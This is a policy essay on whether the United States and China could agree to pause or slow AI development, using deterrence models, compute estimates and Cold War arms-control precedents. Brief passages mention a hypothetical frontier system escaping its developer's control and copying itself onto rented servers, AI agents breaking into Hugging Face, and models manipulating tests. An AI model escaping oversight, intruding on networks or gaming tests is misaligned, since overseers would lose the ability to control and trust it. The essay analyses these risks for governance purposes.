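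Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, doubling every six months. A secret programme that began after two years of honest compliance could therefore catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would happen after 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to a pause.

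These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. They also account for the resources used in monitoring but not the harm of showing secrets to a rival's inspectors. Including that harm would make the dates earlier.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, far below the 75% in the simple model, because cheating is only modestly more attractive than cooperation. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. This may be tolerable if the aim is to make cheating not worth the risk, but much less so if a single success could be catastrophic.

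Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario behind the paper, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% after a 36-month mutual pause. At first, the threat to respond to cheating by resuming the race is again not credible, because the leader would rather keep waiting than rejoin such a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but the cost of monitoring ends the agreement about four months later. An agreement between governments that feared risks this high would therefore need another penalty, such as sanctions or a way to disable the cheating country's data centres.

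A country might also leave openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely on verification alone. A state could quit such an agreement quickly, but its rival could restart quickly too, so the first to leave would find it hard to build a large lead. The paper predicts that this would make the agreement more stable, provided that the verification works and the agreement addresses the danger.

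### Who is ahead when the freeze begins

A pause would preserve the two countries' relative positions on the day it starts, which is an old Chinese objection to arms control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, recalls in Townhall that when he told a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

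How far behind China would be depends on whether the two sides compare models or computing power. The gap in models is small. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) puts the American lead in Stanford's comparison at 39 points in March, which on the usual scale for such rankings means users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. But in June David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The same article reports that a new open model, GLM-5.2, had impressed Silicon Valley by matching leading American models at long tasks.

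The gap in computing power is very large. In November, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

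That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the high figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI data centre | Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger, about 81,000 |
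| Time there for a run of 10²⁶ operations | about 2.5 days | about 36 days |
| Data centres of all kinds, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts |

The training times assume, as before, that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The national totals come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) and include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. They make China look closer to the United States than it is, because China's AI chips are weaker and scarcer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

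These figures give each government a reason to refuse a pause. American officials could argue that the race in models is close and that a pause would give up their advantage in chips just when they need it. They could add that China's chip industry would use the time to catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

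Chinese officials could answer that, in the same forecast, Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each unit of memory by 2028, up from nearly three times. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If a pause stopped training but let both countries keep buying chips, China could end the pause with a good model but far less capacity than the United States to build the next one.

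The two countries would not necessarily find a pause easier to agree on if they were closer in capability. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries would pay for. Parity would weaken the complaint about being frozen in second place, but it would make a short period of cheating more valuable.

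Gan also varies how much control each country could expect if the race resumed. With equal shares, the agreement lasts up to 18.9 months. If the leader could expect 55%, the limit falls to 10.8 months, because the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat. If the follower could expect 55%, the limit rises to 25.7 months. A pause can last only as long as the country with less to gain has reason to comply, so an American offer that kept China clearly second would be fragile even if China signed it.

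### Trading throttling for a slower pace

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must therefore be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's supplies. The obvious ones to throttle are chips, chipmaking equipment and computing power rented abroad, since China has trouble replacing them.

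Such a bargain would need roughly four steps:

1. The United States offers a slowdown that binds its own companies as well as China's.
2. It says which supplies it will cut, and by how much, if China refuses.
3. If China refuses, it makes the cuts.
4. If China accepts, it holds the cuts back for as long as China complies.

China can refuse a slowdown and keep catching up unless it faces a threat to its chip supply. Under such a threat, refusing would mean trying to catch up with fewer chips while American companies continued at full speed. Accepting would slow those companies too, so Beijing would have more reason to agree.

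In the simple model, suppose throttling would lower China's payoff by 30 if it refused to join. China then does better by joining if *q* is at most (*V* + 30)/(*V* + *L*), so the highest chance of being cheated that it can tolerate rises from 0.09 to 0.36. If throttling also follows when the United States catches China cheating, *S* rises from 20 to 50, and the chance of detection needed falls only from 0.75 to 0.60. The threat would therefore do more to get China to sign than to stop it cheating afterwards.

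The United States does have leverage through its control of chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling would not make up the difference. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

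But the United States already uses much of this leverage. It tightened its chip controls again on 16 November without asking for a slowdown in return, and each new restriction leaves it with less to threaten. It could offer to relax existing controls instead, but that would make a pause harder to police, because more chips would help China catch up faster after a secret restart. Gan's figures suggest that cutting the flow of ideas to a follower would delay it more than slowing its hardware would. Halving that flow adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

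China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs. In autumn 2025 it limited shipments of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) reports that this forced Washington to delay a major expansion of export controls as part of a one-year trade truce. By the end of that year, the administration was holding back new controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Caro (2026), in *America’s freedom to slow A.I. is priced in magnets*, distinguishes having a lead from being able to keep the policies that protect it.

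A broad economic threat would be expensive for the United States to carry out. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, estimates that decoupling from the Chinese economy would cost the country more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade (McFaul, 2026, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*). Restricting chip supplies alone would cost far less, but Chinese retaliation could spread the damage to other industries.

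Beijing also has to believe that the United States would both carry out the threat and lift it after a deal. American policy in November was mixed. Nine days after the new restrictions, Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, criticised the administration for being willing to relax controls on chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them robustly, and considers a path between the two more likely. A government on that middle path would struggle to convince Beijing of either the threat or the promise to lift it.

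An open threat would also strengthen Chinese suspicion that a slowdown is meant to contain China. Amodei's September essay had already added to that suspicion by asking for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A private warning and a public offer of equal limits would probably work better than a public ultimatum, because Xi could accept the offer without appearing to give in.

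### Obstacles within each country

A government that signs a pause has to restrain several competing companies. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the American industry has not agreed on what slowing down means. A standard could be based on what models can do, how much computing power is used, or how companies divide staff and chips between serving customers and building new systems. Part of the industry has not joined the calls to slow down, and Leicht warns that if a single large developer kept going, the risk would be almost as high as before.

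More companies mean more chances of a breach. If a country has five frontier developers, and each has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 77%. The other government would face a 23% risk of a violation, when in the simple model it could tolerate only 9% if no one caught the offender in time. The risk would be the same even if the first government were entirely sincere.

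US competition law is another obstacle to a pause, because rivals that agree to hold back new products may be breaking it. Leicht notes that, by some accounts, the president could use antitrust provisions to stop the companies from coordinating. A government that wanted a pause could remove this obstacle, but Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

China's government has more power than the US government to order its companies to stop, but it would be stopping a crowded and fast-growing industry. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's Doubao assistant has 345 million monthly users, and they tracked more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 operators. Local authorities also have a stake in the industry, and at Horinger villages have made way for data centres.

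Investors in both countries have paid for growth that a pause would postpone. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Horinger campus so far at $6.4 billion. If its equipment lasts five years and half of it is for training, a year's pause would waste about $640 million of that spending, unless Huawei could sell the spare capacity to customers. Most pause proposals would let companies keep earning money from their present models, so revenue need not collapse. But a company whose share price assumes much better models next year could still lose much of its value.

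Some American companies also profit from the race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when they pressed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Both won large defence contracts. The threat may be real, but these profits mean that well-funded companies will argue against a pause whatever the evidence on safety.

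The political leaders have mostly sided with the opponents. The Center for American Progress reported that Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the simple model, this sets *q* at 1, and no agreement is worth joining on that assumption. Neither government had formally offered the other a mutual pause, so Bessent was predicting how China would respond to one, though Beijing's rejection of a slower pace that month seemed to confirm his prediction.

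His statement is also too strong for a short pause by the United States alone. In Gan's simplified formula, a leader that halts stays ahead for

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the ratio of that progress to what the follower achieves through its own research. A lead of six months and a *T* of 12 months imply a *δ* of about 0.13 and a *u* of about 3.9. With the same *δ*, a lead of two and a half months, close to Asia Society's estimate, gives a *u* of about 0.5 and a *T* of only three months. So the United States could probably afford to stop for a few months, but whether it could afford a year depends on which estimate of its lead is right.

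The effect of a one-sided slowdown also depends on its form. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month American halt devoted to safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A rule that makes researchers work with older models, similar to Amodei's waiting period, instead raises it from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late in the process and lets an unrestrained rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Both results assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the rival's programme stays dangerous after that, the risk is 94% even with the 12-month halt. So even if one country can manage a pause alone, it may not make the world much safer.

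### Whether a serious incident would change minds

Advocates reply that a serious incident could remove many of these obstacles within weeks. Their best-known precedent, the Cuban missile crisis, comes from McGuire, who opposes bargaining over chip controls. American and Soviet nuclear talks had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, and produced two agreements within nine months of it. McGuire adds that China's present leaders have had no comparable experience.

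In one of Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical futures, such an experience comes when a frontier system breaks out of its developer's control and copies itself onto many rented servers. The United States and China then agree to slow or stop new training runs. In the simple model, an event like this would lead each government to consider a catastrophe more damaging or more likely. Raising *K* from 0 to 200 would halve the chance of detection that a pause requires.

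The incidents of 2026 have not led to a pause so far. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, but Trump and Bessent continued to reject a pause. All the known victims could recover, and the most prominent incidents involved American models. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. An accident in China might therefore do more to bring about a pause than a larger one in the United States.

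An incident could also make cheating more attractive. If a system escaped by breaking into well-defended networks, it would have shown that it could be used as a powerful weapon. Suppose the shock raises *K* to 200 but also adds 50 to the gain from secret development. The higher *K* alone would lower the required chance of detection from 0.75 to 0.38, but the added gain raises it to 0.56, which cancels nearly half of the improvement. Military and intelligence agencies would probably be the first to notice the system's value as a weapon, and they would have a strong voice in any decision made during a crisis.

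To prepare for such a moment, Wagman would have the two governments negotiate "when to brake" rather than how fast to go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in the use of computing power. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

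An agreement to pause only if warning signs appear would be easier to sign than an immediate pause, because neither government would give anything up at signing or know who would be ahead when the pause began. It would be harder to carry out. Most of the warning signs would appear first inside a company, which would have a strong incentive to explain them away, and the government whose companies were ahead would be tempted to accept the explanation.

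## What earlier agreements show about small steps and moratoriums

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both small steps and a pause. They set up ways to warn each other about crises and missile launches, and for almost three years they stopped testing nuclear weapons. Advocates of small steps conclude from that period that modest measures last and that they lead to larger ones. When the two governments agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, Kennedy (1963) called it a "first step" and hoped that "more encompassing measures will follow". Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles, not security spirals*, counts such measures as a success and stresses that they started small. The evidence that modest measures last is good, though it comes mostly from US-Soviet relations and much less from US-China ones. The evidence that they lead to larger measures is weaker.

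### The hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed a direct communications line during disarmament talks before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but they agreed on one only after the crisis. Each promised to deliver the other's emergency messages promptly to its own head of government. According to *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024), the link carried text because its planners feared that a leader's tone or a hurried translation could make a crisis worse.

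One account lists nine crises between 1967 and 2003 in which leaders used the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages, some of which gave notice of military movements. But Henry Kissinger later said that heated American messages had raised tension in a few exchanges, including one during the India-Pakistan war of 1971.

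Soviet officials were alarmed when President Carter used the hotline outside a crisis, and asked him not to do it again. Messages on an emergency line get immediate attention, but the line gives working officials little practice. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where translators and technical staff handle routine notices. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988 and more than 15,000 in 1997, by which time 18 more agreements relied on them. An AI incident channel for technical staff would resemble these centres more than the hotline.

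The United States and the Soviet Union also kept improving their hotline when relations were bad. Talks on adding fax machines opened in August 1983 and ended in an agreement in July 1984, according to the U.S. State Department's account. Between those dates, the Soviet Union refused to schedule further talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Ge argues in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, written for a Chinese military journal in 2016, that a poor political climate holds such measures back, citing the early 1980s as an example. The fax agreement is an exception, perhaps because it did not limit either side's weapons.

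### Incidents at sea

By the late 1960s American and Soviet ships were bumping into each other and aircraft were making mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the American aircraft carrier Essex, but the Soviet Union did not accept the proposal until November 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. They promised to avoid collisions, to stop simulating attacks and shining lights at each other's bridges, and to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. They also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

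In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the number of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lehman had an interest in saying so, but Ge, an officer in China's military, reaches the same conclusion. The annual reviews have continued with occasional gaps, and officers from the two navies met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agreement has lasted because navies run it and politicians mostly leave it alone.

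It may also have lasted because it left open the hardest question, which was whether to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union wanted them, but the United States would accept only general rules of conduct, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more than 500 knots. With no agreed distance, the two sides could argue about whether a pass like that broke the rules. Two governments that promised to report "serious" AI incidents without defining them could similarly argue about which incidents qualified.

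### Notice of missile launches

A test missile looks much like an attack in its first minutes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. SALT II, an arms treaty signed in 1979, would have extended the rule, but President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the extension never took effect.

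Negotiators avoided that risk in 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had already put very similar wording on launch notices into the draft of START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. In mid-May the United States proposed signing that part separately, and the two foreign ministers did so on 31 May, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The agreement requires each government to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact.

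This small agreement has lasted longer than the treaties around it. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the launch notices, and the commander of Russia's missile forces has said that both sides still send them (TASS, *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*). Russia even notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. The notice reduced the risk that Americans would misread the launch, but it did not prevent the attack.

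Attempts to expand on this failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from early-warning systems around the clock. A second agreement that year covered space launches and shorter-range missiles. Disputes over American missile defences, funding, liability and tax kept both agreements from taking effect. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notice agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties share too few security interests.

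### Whether small steps led to larger ones

Talks on each larger agreement had begun before the smaller measure was agreed, so the order of the agreements doesn't by itself show that the small steps led to the larger ones. For example, the hotline agreement came 46 days before the treaty that banned most kinds of nuclear test, but talks on that treaty were already under way.

| Small measure | Larger agreement | When talks on the larger one began |
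|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 20 June 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 1958 |
| Incidents at Sea, 25 May 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 26 May 1972 | 1969, two years before the naval talks |
| Launch notices, 31 May 1988 | START, 31 July 1991 | 1982 |

Launch notices came directly out of the larger negotiation rather than leading to it. The 1971 promises on launches and nuclear accidents also grew out of discussions about limiting weapons.

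Other causes explain the large treaties at least as well as earlier small steps do. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into the agreements of 1963. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear forces, and both wanted to spend less on the arms race. Ge lists parity and cost among the main reasons for the agreements of that period. China has not caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons or computing power, so this part of the history gives little reason to expect an AI incident channel to lead to limits on AI.

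The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that small measures produced people and procedures that later agreements could use. The first director of the hotline, Colonel Charles Fitzgerald, went on to translate at the SALT I talks. The risk reduction centres later carried the notices that START required. If the American and Chinese governments decided to limit AI, experienced staff and a working channel would help them start faster, but would not make them decide to do it.

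The United States and China might not want to start with small steps. Yu (2022) writes that China, like the Soviet Union, has stressed building good relations with the United States from the top down. The launch notices show that a large negotiation can still produce a small, useful measure along the way.

### The testing moratorium of 1958–61

By 1958, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October that year, and the United States and Britain stopped testing the same day. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November and then stopped too. Each government had announced what it would do without signing an agreement, and there were no inspectors.

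The nuclear testing moratorium weakened before it collapsed. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. Over the next two months it set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever detonated, at about 50 megatons.

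A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States answered with an underground test within about two weeks but didn't start an atmospheric series until April 1962. The moratorium had restricted explosions but not preparations, which gave an advantage to whichever side planned to restart first. An AI pause would have the same weakness if it stopped training but let companies keep buying chips and preparing new runs. A pause limited to the United States and China would also leave out developers elsewhere, just as the moratorium didn't stop France from testing.

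### The quarrel over inspections

A nuclear explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, and the instruments of the time could not always tell it from an earthquake. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts agreed on the outline of a worldwide monitoring network, with inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. New American data soon suggested that the network would miss more underground tests than the experts had thought.

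The governments then argued about how many visits to allow. The United States at one stage wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, but by early 1963 it would have accepted seven. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three because it regarded inspection as a cover for spying.

Suppose monitors recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited seven of the 100 sites at random would have about a 53% chance of catching at least one test. With three visits, the chance would be about 27%. If only one tremor were a secret test, the chances would fall to 7% and 3%. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but their visits would still serve to deter secret tests rather than prove that none had taken place.

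The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect these tests from outside, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Its three original parties have not tested in the atmosphere since.

They kept testing underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests so far have taken place, so the treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development. The main danger in choosing measures by how well they can be checked is that they can leave much of the important activity unrestricted. AI release notices have a similar gap because they don't cover models used only internally, and governments that start with them would need to close it soon afterwards.

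A later moratorium on nuclear tests held much better. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and none of them carried out a declared test for decades afterwards, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests never came into force. By then seismic instruments had improved greatly. The two largest nuclear powers had also carried out more than 1,700 tests between them, so they had less to learn from another test. The moratorium may not last. CGTN (2025) reported that President Trump had ordered tests to resume, claiming that other countries appeared to be testing.

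An AI pause today would resemble the first moratorium more than the second, because hidden training is still hard to rule out and companies expect to gain a great deal from the next model.

### What happened when the other side was China

China's reluctance to answer hotlines is older than its rivalry with the United States over technology. During a border conflict in 1969, Soviet leaders tried to reach Mao Zedong by a direct line, but Chinese operators refused to connect "Soviet revisionists", according to Witherspoon and colleagues. President Nixon and Kissinger proposed a hotline to China in 1971 and got no reply. The United States and China set up a line for their leaders in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link in 2008.

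In February 2023, after a suspected Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The refusal may have been deliberate, but China's chain of command also slows such calls, because its military may not talk to a foreign counterpart in a crisis until party leaders have agreed on what to say. Better equipment would not have solved either problem. An AI channel could run into the same delay if technical staff in Beijing needed political approval before answering a simple question.

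After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues. It also suspended talks on climate change, which had nothing to do with Taiwan or the armed forces. That weakens the argument that having civilian agencies run an AI channel would protect it from political disputes. An agreement to send notices automatically, even during disputes, might survive better than a series of meetings, because suspending meetings is a familiar way to protest.

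In 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It was hard to enforce partly because of its wording. An investigator who traced an intrusion to a Chinese network would also have to show that the government knew about it and wanted to give a company an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A promise about AI would be stronger if it depended on something outsiders could observe, such as the date of a release.

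A single advance notice of a missile test is limited evidence that China would accept a formal notice agreement with the United States. In September 2024, China notified several countries, including the United States, before launching an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. Alberque and colleagues saw this as a possible shift, since China had long refused a formal agreement with Washington, citing operational security and foreign intelligence gathering. China has had such an agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not object to them in principle.

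On 6 July 2026 China launched what appeared to be a submarine missile towards the Pacific. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had been notified, but the US State Department complained that its notice came only a few hours before the test and gave too little detail, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. In August, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). China had not broken any agreement with the United States, because none set a deadline for notice. The notice given in 2024 was welcome, but without a written rule it did not lead to a regular practice.

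The 2024 nuclear statement has fared slightly better. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No country can inspect another's chain of command closely enough to check this, and neither leader promised to allow inspections. Still, Lonergan points out that China's account of the September 2026 summit echoed the statement and applied the principle of human control to AI in general. This is the closest that recent US-China relations have come to one small step leading to another, though the second commitment is vaguer.

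Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that accords between the United States and China since 1998 already contain the mechanisms that made the Incidents at Sea Agreement work. But the two countries have never shared a nuclear scare like the Cuban missile crisis, and Chinese officials have worried that rules for safe encounters would legitimise American military activity near their coast. Chinese officials may be more willing to use a channel about AI accidents, because such accidents threaten China directly.

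Even so, people who have negotiated with China are cautious. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. The officials gave only two a better-than-even chance of useful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. With so few respondents, the survey is mainly evidence of how past failures have shaped the officials' expectations.

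### Replacement and false comfort

Advocates of a pause have reason to fear that small agreements will take the place of larger ones. The partial test ban treaty of 1963 removed the fallout that had made testing a public issue, and negotiators took another 33 years to finish a treaty banning all tests. The dispute over inspections might have delayed a complete ban just as long anyway, but the partial ban removed much of the pressure to settle it. Similarly, the founders of the Hague Code of Conduct, under which many countries exchange notices of missile launches, expected to expand it after 2002 but never have.

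Waiting for a larger agreement can also do harm. The United States held back its notices under the Hague Code until 2010 because it had tied them to a more ambitious scheme with Russia that never took effect. Soviet negotiators made a similar mistake in the early 1980s, when they refused to discuss confidence-building measures apart from a full arms treaty. The 1988 agreement shows that negotiators can sign the easy part and keep working on the rest. For AI, the two governments could start sending incident notices while they discuss slowing AI development, as long as neither treats the notices as a reason to end those talks.

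A government may also rely on a warning channel that fails when it is needed. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the radar crew. Likewise, an AI notice would not help the people defending a network if it never got past the foreign ministry.

Countries sometimes fail to use the hotlines they have set up. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The two countries had agreed to notify each other of missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. They also had hotlines, but Indian officials did not use them to warn Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident at a press conference 48 hours later, and some Pakistani leaders still think it fired the missile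 on purpose. This may be the closest precedent for an AI accident between rivals, since India had the means and good reason to explain what had happened.

Regular tests could catch some of these failures. The original American hotline terminal was tested every hour. Drills for an AI channel would need to include the two contact points, the technical staff who must act on an alert, and the senior officials who must approve a reply. No drill can guarantee an answer in a real crisis, so both governments should keep their own monitoring even if a channel exists.

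### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments owned the missiles and ships covered by these agreements and could order their own officers to comply. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) points out that AI is largely a private-sector invention and that no state has a monopoly on it. A government cannot report an accident that a company has hidden from it. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, which may be few enough for officials to deal with each one directly. That estimate is less reassuring because anyone can modify open-weight models.

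AI is also harder to count than missiles. A missile needs a launcher, and satellites can see a test launch, whereas a dangerous change to a model may leave no outward sign. Inspectors can count chips, but that count becomes less informative every year as algorithms improve.

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies in these earlier agreements may be how fast AI changes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits to the hotline, and the circuits began working in 1978. The 1988 agreement still covers the same two kinds of missile after 38 years. An AI agreement that defined a powerful model by today's standards could be out of date within a year, and several generations of models would appear during a seven-year wait for new equipment. The officials who run an AI agreement would need authority to revise its thresholds regularly, without negotiating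 a new agreement each time.

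## What makes a measure acceptable to both governments

Neither government has published a list of the AI measures it would accept. The best evidence comes from people who have dealt with both governments and from what each government has put in writing.

### A survey of former officials and AI safety experts

The most direct evidence is the survey that Kimmel published shortly before the September summit. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues. Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress despite all the ways such talks tend to fail, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from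 advanced AI.

The former officials and the Track II group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but disagreed on whether it would work. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software above 50% for feasibility. Kimmel thinks the software work might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

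Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- the danger that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel explains that experts can discuss the first three in technical terms and that the two governments' interests in them generally align. Fixing open-source software is not among the four, probably because respondents thought it less important or because the Track II group had less confidence in it than the officials did.

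In a group of only seven people, if a single official had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the average would have risen by 0.29 points, or about 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. That could easily move a topic over the 50% line. Kimmel also found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, so they may agree with each other more than a random sample of experts would. No Chinese officials took part, so the feasibility ratings are based on outsiders' guesses about what Beijing would accept.

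The survey is too small to rank the topics reliably. The gap between former officials and Track II participants is more informative because it fits their different experience. The former officials have watched China suspend talks over Taiwan, while Track II participants mostly meet Chinese experts who want to cooperate but cannot commit their government. The officials' pessimism may be somewhat out of date, since much of their experience comes from before AI models could break into well-defended networks.

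### Common ground in official and company documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers read the documents in their original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

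| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | unreliable systems, too little information for users | using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
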